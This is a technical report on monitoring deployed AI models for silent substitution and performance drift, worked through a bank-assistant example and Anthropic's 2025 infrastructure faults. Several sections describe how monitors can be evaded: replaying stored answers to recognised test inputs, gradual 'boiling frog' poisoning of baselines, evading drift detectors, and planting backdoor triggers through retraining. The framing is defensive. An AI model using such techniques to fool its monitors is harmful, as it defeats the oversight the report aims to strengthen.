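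With these settings, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange, at $2.2 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier method that needs only text, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87. B3IT costs more than log-probability tracking mostly because it makes 15 requests for each hourly check instead of one. At ten requests an hour, log-probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year.

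The team tried up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Reasoning models were harder to test, and two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning, so the team could not see the first token. A border input for one model is only slightly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so a customer needs a new set after each approved update. A new set costs less than half a cent per endpoint.

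In an earlier trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes on eight of them. One change is well confirmed, because Together AI recorded in its public changelog that it began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion weights on 29 January 2026. Two changes to DeepSeek-V3 copies at other providers may have had a similar cause, because Together had redirected that model a few days before. The other five have no public explanation.

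Eight changes in 23 days would amount to 2.4 a year per endpoint, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability survey. The two surveys covered different endpoints with different thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more common. The B3IT trial counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four, so it would have missed a faulty update that the provider withdrew after two days.

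### Using the weights to design or check the test

An operator who holds the weights can examine the model's internal values to find inputs whose answers would change if somebody altered the weights, instead of searching for such inputs by trial and error. The operator keeps these inputs as a fingerprint and can send them to the public endpoint as any customer could. One such method, ESF (2025), chooses the inputs by analysing the values in the network's next-to-last layer, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Fingerprints like this are useful when, for example, a bank holds an approved copy of the model but another company runs the servers.

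A copy of the weights also makes it possible to check individual answers. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which compares a provider's output with a trusted reference run. It relies on the fact that software does not choose tokens in a truly random way. Many inference programs add a random number to each token's score and pick the highest total:

*total_i = score_i + T × noise_i*

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same seed gets the same noise, so an honest provider and the verifier should nearly always choose the same token, even at high temperatures.

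Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 at *T* = 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the model outputs the first token. In a quantised copy the scores might be 1.9 and 1.15, which makes the totals 2.2 and 2.25, so the copy outputs the second token. The verifier, using the approved weights, finds that the total for the provider's token is 0.2 below the highest. One gap like this is weak evidence, because rounding can cause small gaps too. The verifier therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

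More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. In tests on three models with up to 30 billion weights, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The largest model's honest answers differed more between two types of GPU, so a sampling temperature of 1.1 was hard to tell from 1.0. That problem disappeared when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

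Checking a text takes less computing than generating it, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time. The bank could keep one trusted server with verified files and use it to check a random sample of real conversations from the other forty. A cheating provider would find it much harder to prepare for these checks than for a fixed list of questions.

The method needs the weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude, although the companies that own those models can. It also needs the provider's sampling code and seed. At temperature 0 there is no noise to reproduce, so a customer can check an open-weight model immediately. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for requests at temperature 0 and use a cheaper one for everything else.

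### Changes that fixed inputs can miss

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. A quantised copy, a new type of GPU and an edited system prompt like Grok's can all shift the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a cheap test can run constantly and trigger a more thorough investigation when it detects a change. The bank might then run a longer benchmark, compare its own settings with the approved ones and ask the supplier what it changed.

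A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise the test inputs. An hourly request from the same account for one token in reply to "x" would be easy to spot. The provider could send those requests to the old model or replay its stored answers. The researchers argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter a large company, but not an intruder with no reputation to lose. Longer, more ordinary questions mixed in with real traffic would be harder to recognise but would cost more.

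Providers can also obstruct the tests unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices in the table above, generating 16 tokens instead of one would raise the yearly cost of log-probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70. That is still cheap, but this kind of test would be impossible if a provider stopped returning log probabilities.

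LoRA fine-tuning is hard to detect with any of the methods tested on TinyChange because it changes the model so little. In a small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. If somebody retrained the bank's adapter slightly, a fixed input might not reveal the change, but comparing the adapter's checksum would, provided the bank holds the file.

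Some changes affect only a fraction of requests. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If each request had an independent 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, ten test requests would all miss the fault 17% of the time. If only one or two reached it, the eight or nine normal answers would make the difference harder to detect. Sending more requests helps, as does testing each server separately, though usually only the operator can do that.

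A change that affects only rare inputs may leave every test answer the same. A backdoor is the extreme case, but ordinary edits can also have this effect. If somebody changed the 2% fee on the bank's help page to 5%, a test with the letter "x" would return the same first token as before, because it would not retrieve that page. A provider that shortened its answers at busy times could also leave the first token unchanged. The bank therefore needs some questions about its own products, with known answers, alongside the one-token tests.

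## Measuring performance drift on live traffic

Live traffic includes questions that an operator didn't think to put in a fixed set of test inputs. But the questions customers ask change from day to day, and usually nobody has checked which answers were right. When a statistic changes, the operator has to work out whether the model changed or customers are asking different questions.

### What can change, and what an operator can measure

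A label is a record of the correct answer, usually made by a person. Only some kinds of drift are visible without labels.

| What changes | Example at the bank | Measurable without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More travel questions in August | Yes |
| Outputs | Longer answers, more refusals | Yes |
| Relation between input and correct answer | The card fee rises, but the help page still gives the old one | Only with extra assumptions |
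| Error rate | Accuracy falls from 92% to 89% | Only as an estimate that rests on assumptions |

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone, and it can be harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, prediction gets easier, because their risk is lower and varies less. But a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would cause concept shift, a change in the relation between input and correct answer, because the same patient data would then imply a different risk.

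A concept shift would occur if the bank raised its fee from 2% to 3% and forgot to update the help page. Customers would ask the same questions and get the same answers as before, but every answer about the fee would be wrong. No statistic computed from the questions and answers alone could reveal this.

In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but the cases behind each answer look the same as before. For example, the share of fraudulent payments might double while each fraud looks like earlier ones. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) shows how to detect label shift without labels, by assuming that nothing else has changed. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) makes the more general point that detectors without labels can find more than covariate shift if the operator makes assumptions. However, the operator can't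 easily tell when an assumption has stopped being true.

### Comparing two periods

The population stability index (PSI) compares how the traffic of two periods divides into categories:

*PSI = Σ (a_i − b_i) ln(a_i / b_i)*

where *b_i* is the baseline share of category *i* and *a_i* is its share now. Suppose 50% of the bank's baseline questions were about cards, 30% about loans and 20% about travel, and the August shares are 40%, 25% and 35%. The three terms are 0.022, 0.009 and 0.084, so the PSI is about 0.12, and most of it comes from travel.

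The common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a large change doesn't account for sample size. With ten categories and 100 questions from each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, compared with about 0.002 for 10,000 questions from each period.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits quantities such as answer length and needs no categories. For every length *x*, it takes the share of answers no longer than *x* in each period, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

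*D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|*

If 60% of baseline answers had at most 80 words and only 48% of this week's do, *D* is at least 0.12. With 1,000 answers from each period, a *D* above 0.061 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100,000 from each, the limit falls to 0.006, and the test raises alarms about differences no customer would notice. An operator with heavy traffic should therefore also set the smallest change that warrants an alarm.

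To compare the meaning of whole texts, the operator can turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a separate model so that similar texts get similar numbers. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the previous section applied to tokens, works on embeddings too. A common kernel is

*k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)*

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by *σ*. If the average similarity is 0.62 within the baseline questions, 0.60 within this week's and 0.58 between the two groups, the statistic is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. A permutation test then shows whether 0.06 is unusual.

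This method can detect a new kind of question that nobody had made a category for, but it doesn't show what is new about it. It also needs a lot of data, since the required sample grows with the number of dimensions (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). The operator must keep the embedding model fixed, or an update to it will look like drift in the traffic.

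### Signals from a language model

Language models offer some further signals that need no labels, or only cheap substitutes for them.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A new prompt line that makes the assistant too cautious | More forbidden questions also raise it; automatic counts can miss partial refusals |
| Answer length | A lower reasoning setting or a limit on output | "2%" and "5%" are equally long |
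| Tool-call pattern | An assistant that has stopped searching the help pages | A search with the wrong terms still counts as a search |
| User ratings | Problems nobody thought to measure | Few customers respond, and they are not typical |
| Scores from a judging model | A general fall in quality over thousands of answers | The judge makes mistakes and can itself change |

One participant in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues expected customers to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A change in which customers respond can therefore lower the ratings. A judging model avoids this problem by scoring every answer, but it may share blind spots with the model it judges. The bank should record the judge's version and regularly compare its scores with those of staff.

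### How many labelled answers it takes

Suppose the assistant answered 92% of questions correctly at approval, and the bank wants to notice a fall to 89%. The number of labelled answers it needs is

*n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²*

where *p₀* is 0.92 and *p₁* is 0.89. For a false alarm rate of 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, *z_α* is 1.645. For 80% power, *z_β* is 0.842. The result is about 560 answers, and the bank would raise an alarm if fewer than about 90.1% of them were correct. At five minutes per answer, the labelling would take 47 hours.

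Detecting a smaller change takes many more labelled answers, about 4,700 for a one-point fall to 91%. The formula also assumes the 92% is exact. If that figure came from a sample too, the bank would need about 1,180 labelled answers from each period to detect the three-point fall, and a small test before launch would make every later comparison less precise.

### Repeated tests and running totals

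Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, a test that runs every hour gives about 88 false alarms a year if nothing changes.

The simplest correction divides the permitted risk among all the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, each of the 8,760 tests would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0006%. Detecting the fall from 92% to 89% would then take about 2,350 labelled answers per test. The operator also has to decide the number of tests in advance.

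Separate tests waste evidence because each one starts from nothing. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence forward:

*S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − r)*

Here *x_t* is the day's error rate and *r* is a reference value, usually halfway between the normal rate and the one the operator wants to detect. If those rates are 8% and 11%, *r* is 9.5%. A day at 11% then adds 1.5 points to the sum and a day at 8% subtracts 1.5, though the sum never goes below 0. If the alarm level is 6 points, four days in a row at 11% trigger the alarm. A single day at 12% adds only 2.5 points, which two days at 8% cancel.

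With 200 labelled answers a day, this rule would give a false alarm about once a year and detect the real fall after four or five days on average. Operators tune CUSUM by setting the average time to a false alarm, known as the average run length. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) point out in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that such a rule is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

### Betting that something has changed

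Another family of tests limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Each test works like a series of bets that something has changed, starting with one unit of money.

Each new case first gets a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of the model's error. The monitor then ranks this score among *n* reference scores from normal operation:

*p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1)*

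where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new score counts as equal to itself. If 4 of 99 reference scores are higher and none is equal, *p* is between 0.04 and 0.05. As long as nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler's money changes by

*M_t = M_{t−1} × [1 + ε(p_t − 0.5)]*

where *ε* is the bet. With *ε* = −1, the gambler bets on unusually high scores. A *p* of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and a *p* of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. The average factor is exactly 1 if nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to win. A running total from a fair game like this is a martingale, and one built on these rankings is a conformal martingale.

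If the game is fair, the chance of the money ever reaching *c* is at most 1/*c* (Ville's inequality, 1939). A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, whereas the hourly tests raise 88 false alarms a year. Thirteen cases in a row with a *p* of 0.05 would be enough to reach 100. Ready-made software exists, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a version with the limit set at 0.1%.

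These monitors can be slow to detect a change that comes late. Some add each new score to the reference set, so after a change the new scores gradually come to look normal. Others keep the reference set fixed but charge a penalty on each bet, because a limited sample shows only roughly what is normal. During a long quiet period the penalties use up the gambler's money, which later bets have to win back. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the median delay of one such monitor was 24 observations when the change came immediately, but 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

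The new monitor divides the starting money among many gamblers, one of whom starts at each step, so the gambler who starts just after the change has not lost any money before it. In a test on photographs, where distortions were added after 8,000 clean images, the new monitor needed 51 observations to detect the change, while the older one needed 245.

Small changes still go undetected. With 1,000 reference observations, the penalty at 95% confidence is about 0.043, so no constant bet has an expected profit if a change moves the average *p* from 0.50 to 0.53. Liu and colleagues also prove that every test with this kind of guarantee must take somewhat longer to detect a change the later it comes. CUSUM doesn't slow down in this way, so it may suit an operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

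The guarantee holds only if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information while nothing has changed. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a conformal martingale on a system that corrects forecasts from three models, using five real data streams such as weather and electricity. With the false-alarm limit set at 5%, at most about 7 of the 135 runs on uncontaminated data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did.

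Real drift could explain some of these alarms, but the complete system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. The monitor alone, given exchangeable scores, raised alarms in at most 1 of 60 runs. One likely cause is that each forecast covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so successive errors were related. The system also adjusted itself after each alarm, which made one large error on the weather data about 12 times larger. Replacing the martingale with a CUSUM-type version did not stop the alarms.

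This was a forecasting system, but customer questions are not exchangeable either. They vary with paydays and weekends, and a customer's second question tends to resemble the first. The bank could sample one question from each conversation and compare each day with the same weekday in other weeks. It should also follow Han and Qu's advice to run the monitor on normal data and count the false alarms before relying on it.

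### Detecting harm with few labels or none

Staff will soon ignore a detector that raises an alarm every August because customers ask about travel. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing label-free methods for raising alarms over harmless shifts like this.

Prinster and colleagues deal with this by running two martingales. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks the model's errors after giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. If the inputs change but the weighting compensates, only the input martingale reacts and the model doesn't need retraining. If both react, the inputs have moved too far from the reference cases for the weighting to compensate. If only the error martingale reacts, the relation between input and correct answer has probably changed.

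On three datasets, with a 1% limit on false alarms, the error monitor was over three times as fast as a sequential test of the error rate itself. On medical spending data, for instance, it needed 116 observations instead of 537. But the monitor needs the correct answer for every case, which the bank seldom has.

Other methods estimate the errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan's AI research group, replaces true errors with predicted ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for imperfect predictions. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that its label-free alarms come not much later than those of a monitor with labels, but that checking its main assumption still takes labelled data. The need for labels seems hard to avoid, because if the assistant and the error predictor both rely on the old help page, neither will detect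 that the fee has changed.

A more promising compromise is to combine a few true labels with many cheap ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate as

*R = ηJ_U + (E_L − ηJ_L)*

where *J_U* is the error rate that a judging model finds among unlabelled answers. *E_L* is the true error rate among a small set of labelled answers, and *J_L* is the judge's error rate on that same set. The weight *η* sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

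Suppose the judge finds errors in 6% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. Staff check another 100 answers and find errors in 10% of them, while the judge finds errors in 7% of the same 100. With *η* = 1, the corrected estimate is 6% + 10% − 7% = 9%. A poor judge makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the method needs no assumption about the judge's quality. The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious lower bound on the current error rate exceeds the upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance.

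The method is slow to detect changes late in a long deployment, because it monitors the average error rate since the start. If the bank's assistant ran for 300 days at 8% and then jumped to 11%, the average would take another 150 days to reach 9%, even with perfect measurement. The bank could restart the average every month, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

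Three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to handle a million tokens at once. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

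About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. The problem was much rarer on other companies' clouds, where misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of traffic on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused models to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

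The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which the postmortem dates to both 25 and 26 August. In December 2024, engineers had found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared because parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit ones, and they added a workaround. The new code fixed what they believed to be the root cause, so they removed the workaround. It had been hiding a worse bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Without the workaround, a fast method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

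Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company does not say what share of requests either TPU fault affected.

Before a release, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries the change on a small group. The evaluations did not detect the problems users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User reports were also inconclusive. In early August they looked like the usual variation in feedback, and later the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if the user had not submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

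Overall averages can hide a fault like the routing error. Anthropic didn't publish how much the error reduced accuracy, so suppose accuracy fell from 92% to 50% on the affected requests. If those were 0.8% of traffic, overall accuracy would fall by a third of a point, and detecting that would take about 41,000 labelled answers. If they were 16%, about 120 would be enough. An operator who measured each group of servers separately would need fewer than ten labelled answers from the faulty group, whatever its share of traffic.

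Anthropic reversed the faulty TPU setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, although the correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. It withdrew the new token-selection code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug there. Finally, it switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

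On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic announced in its status updates, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier update in which the company said "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. That was true for most of August but not for the worst hour.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, and promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening user privacy. The continuous evaluations would address the routing error most directly, provided they cover every group of servers. These changes may be one reason Anthropic could rule out its inference layer so quickly when users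 complained about Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

### Missing baselines, thresholds and ground truth

Other operators have similar trouble deciding what counts as normal. For its March 2026 report, AI 800-4, NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The workshops included 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting of the NIST AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250, but these figures add up to 216.

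Participants lacked good ground truth (reliable correct answers to compare with the model's) as well as baselines and thresholds. Without ground truth, an evaluator often can't tell whether an answer is right, so a baseline or threshold for accuracy is of little use. Some kinds of decline become visible only after long tracking, which requires extra logging.

One participant asked how drift monitoring changes when its results lead quickly to interventions. Such interventions can do harm, as when the automatic response to alarms in Han and Qu's forecasting system made a large error worse. Participants also disagreed about how often to monitor, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring is literally continuous.

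The NIST report records these opinions but does not recommend thresholds. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before the work of Liu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. Their methods help control false alarms and make better use of scarce labels, but an operator still has to decide how large a decline matters. If the bank's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 89% means 300 more wrong answers. Whether that justifies withdrawing the assistant depends on whether the errors concern branch opening hours or loan terms.

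## Telling deliberate manipulation from ordinary drift

A drift alarm shows that a statistic has changed, but not why. If the accuracy of the bank's assistant falls from 92% to 89% in August, customers may be asking harder questions about travel, an overnight copy of the help pages may have failed, or somebody may be feeding the system false information. The alarm could look the same in all three cases, yet each needs a different response.

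Even innocent causes of drift are hard to tell apart. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity falls, subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match subscribers with their listening records and filled in zeros, even though their listening hasn't changed.

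Confusing these two causes leads to bad estimates of the damage. The team tested two ways of estimating a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without new labels. Importance weighting assumes the users have changed. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 when the records had changed instead. Optimal transport assumes the records have changed. Its estimate was off by 0.05 when this was true and by 0.41 when it was not. Assuming nothing had changed gave errors of 0.09 to 0.12.

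Leest and colleagues' method reproduces both kinds of change on older, labelled data and measures the model's performance there, which generally gave better estimates. It also helps operators decide what to repair. In one simulated week, a failed match affected a large share of the records but hardly hurt the model, while a changed payment code did more harm. But Leest and colleagues simulated only accidental faults, and their method works best when the operator has already identified them. An attacker could imitate either kind of change by sending unusual questions or by corrupting data before it reaches the model.

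### Narrowing down the cause

The bank can start by comparing the hashes of its files and loaded settings with the approved ones, since this takes only minutes. A mismatch points to tampering or a failed release, and the change tickets may show which. If the hashes all match, the cause could still be an approved change, an altered weight in memory, a hardware fault or something in the data.

Next, the bank replays saved inputs from the baseline period and from the past week through both the live system and a clean copy. The clean copy is the approved model and software on a separate machine that the bank trusts. The bank runs each input several times on both because answers vary. Each saved input should contain the complete text that the model received, including the retrieved help pages.

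| Result of the replay | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The live system does worse than the clean copy on the same inputs | Inference software, hardware, routing or altered memory |
| Both do well on old inputs and badly on recent ones | Customers' questions or the retrieved pages |
| Both do worse than before on old inputs | An approved update, or a fault that the clean copy shares |
| Both do well on everything | A fault that comes and goes, or a change in how the bank scores answers |

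If recent inputs are the problem, the bank can repeat the test with an older copy of the retrieval index. If the answers then return to normal, the cause is probably a page that somebody added or edited after the date of that copy.

Splitting the drop by user, region, topic and server narrows the search further. A fall in accuracy from 92% to 89% could come from four faulty servers out of forty, each at 62%, while the rest work normally. A similar fall could come from a change in the mix of questions. Suppose the assistant gets 80% of travel questions right and 95% of all others. If travel grows from 20% to 35% of the questions, overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89.75%, even though accuracy on each topic is unchanged.

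| Where the drop appears | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but in no single topic | A different mix of questions | The same weeks of last year |
| On one group of servers | A fault or tampering on those machines | Software versions, memory errors, login records |
| In one region | A routing error or a local change, such as a new card rule | Routing rules and local news |
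| In one topic | An outdated or false help page | Who edited the page, and when |
| Among a few accounts | Unusual customers or an organised campaign | The accounts' age, timing and similarity |

The bank should confirm any such finding on fresh data. If it compares forty servers with a false alarm rate of 5% for each, about two will look faulty by chance.

Finally, someone has to check the upstream data, meaning everything that other systems or outsiders supply. If a help-page import stopped on Tuesday night, that is a good explanation for wrong answers on Wednesday. An import that worked but brought in a false page needs more investigation, because the page's author may have been careless or dishonest.

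### Signs of intent

These tests can locate a change, but they rarely prove that somebody intended it. Circumstances can help to show intent. Forty accounts opened on the same afternoon are more suspicious than forty long-standing ones, and an error that consistently benefits one seller is also suspicious.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) also notes that an attacker first studies the deployed system and then adapts to it. There is no reason to expect this of natural changes. If the bank's filter blocks transfers above a certain risk score and requests begin to cluster just below it, seasonal change is an unlikely explanation.

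Statistics can sometimes separate attacks from natural shifts. *USAD* (2026) compared batches of ordinary photographs from a slightly different collection with batches of images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. Its best statistic separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9996, though at the default threshold it wrongly flagged 7.77% of the harmless batches. This is encouraging, but altered images carry a distinctive kind of noise that a false statement in good English lacks. An attacker's questions would also normally arrive mixed with everyone else's rather than in separate batches.

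### Manipulation through data the system learns from

Comparing hashes may not reveal an attacker who supplies false data through feedback forms, retraining sets or the retrieval index. A false page can change answers as soon as the index includes it, but false ratings have no effect until the bank retrains the model, perhaps months later, and by then the accounts that sent them may be inactive. The bank therefore needs to record the source and date of every training example. If it suspects one source, it can retrain a test copy without that source's data and see whether the fault disappears.

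Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, use the term adversarial concept drift for false data that imitates a real change in the world. They distinguish scattered false records, which mostly slow a model's adaptation to real changes, from groups of false records that form a believable pattern. Such a group can also set off a drift alarm and make the system retrain on the false data. Even if experts recognise the records as false, they have lost time they could have spent labelling real ones.

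The researchers measured the effect using twelve data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records each. They either gave 5% to 25% of the records a wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records. They then compared five standard drift detectors with their own neural network, which gives less influence to suspicious records during training.

With 5% or 10% wrong labels, all the detectors still worked acceptably. At higher levels, the standard ones failed to trigger classifier updates at the right time, and the classifier's accuracy often approached that of random guessing. With the new detector, accuracy never dropped sharply, even with 25% wrong labels. However, the experiment used randomly placed wrong labels, which are closer to careless data entry than to the work of the skilled attacker Korycki and Krawczyk describe. A real attacker would concentrate on the records that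 do the most damage.

### How slow poisoning moves the baseline

Many monitors update their baseline regularly so that ordinary changes don't keep triggering alarms. These updates also give an attacker a way to change what counts as normal. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines such attacks on a detector of unusual network traffic and presents a defence.

A year earlier, the same group's *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had tested the detector on data from Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes. Each week, the detector learned the four patterns that best described normal traffic, and the following week it raised an alarm if traffic did not fit them. An attacker who planned to flood part of the network could send junk traffic the week before, so that the detector would learn to treat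 surges there as normal.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After a week in which the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links, it missed 24%. If the attacker instead raised the volume by only 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected. The researchers called this gradual approach a "boiling frog" strategy. Letting the detector learn more than four patterns did not solve the problem.

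The same could happen to the bank's customer ratings. Suppose 4% of ratings are negative and the monitor raises an alarm if this share rises by more than one percentage point in a week. A campaign that adds half a point each week would bring the share to 10% after twelve weeks without triggering an alarm. If the monitor instead compared each week's share with the original 4%, it would raise an alarm in the third week.

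### Attacks on the drift detector

An attacker who knows about a drift detector can try to defeat both the detector and the model. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) studies malicious programs altered to keep drift signals small, and measures those signals with the population stability index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, among others.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests how well attacks work against a malware classifier and a drift detector together. In its setting, human analysts can inspect only the 500 files the detector ranks as most unusual (one of the two datasets has about 6,200 files in a month). An attack succeeds only if the classifier accepts the malicious file and the detector leaves it out of those 500. The attacker does not know the models but has 10% of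 the original training data.

Against the classifier alone, larger changes to a file generally worked better, and the largest succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on that dataset. With CADE, one of the drift detectors, also in place, increasing the changes beyond a certain size made the attack less successful, because the files no longer resembled anything in the training data. An attacker therefore has to change a file enough that the classifier labels it harmless, but not so much that the detector flags it.

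Attackers can also exploit the detector itself. The system retrains on the files that the detector ranks as most unusual, so an attacker can submit harmless but odd-looking files in the hope that the system will select them. These files are hard to reject because they can all have correct labels. After 100 such files entered a training set of over 22,000, a hidden trigger made the classifier accept 87% to 100% of malicious files. With some detectors, adding more poisoned files lowered the combined success rate, because the detector learned to place files with the trigger further from ordinary ones.

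Yang and colleagues assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, which made the attacker's task easier. Even so, the bank should not put conversations that a monitor flags as unusual straight into the next training set.

### Baselines that an attacker cannot easily move

A frozen reference set is the most direct protection against slow poisoning. It consists of questions with verified answers that the bank collected before deployment and stored where the retraining software can't alter them. Live data never enters it automatically. The set becomes outdated when, for example, the bank actually raises its card fee, so staff have to revise it through the same approval process as any other change.

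The bank can also limit each source's influence. Suppose 1,000 customers each send one rating and 20 other accounts send 50 each. Those 20 accounts supply half of all the ratings. If the bank counts only one rating per account, their share falls to about 2%. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* gives a mathematical basis for such limits by deriving bounds on what poisoning can achieve when an attacker has full or limited control. A cap works only if accounts are hard to create, which is usually true at a bank but not on a public forum.

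The monitor should compare new data with older baselines as well as the latest one. A difference from both last week's and last year's baselines suggests a sudden change, while a difference from last year's alone suggests a slow one.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) examines detectors that compare a recent window of fixed length with reference data. It proves that every common choice of reference data leaves some changes undetectable, even with unlimited data.

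| Reference data | Changes the detector cannot see |
|---|---|
| The window just before the current one | Patterns that repeat once per window |
| A fixed initial period | Later patterns that repeat once per window and have the same average as the initial period |
| Everything up to the current window | Changes within the initial period, if later data stay constant at that period's average |

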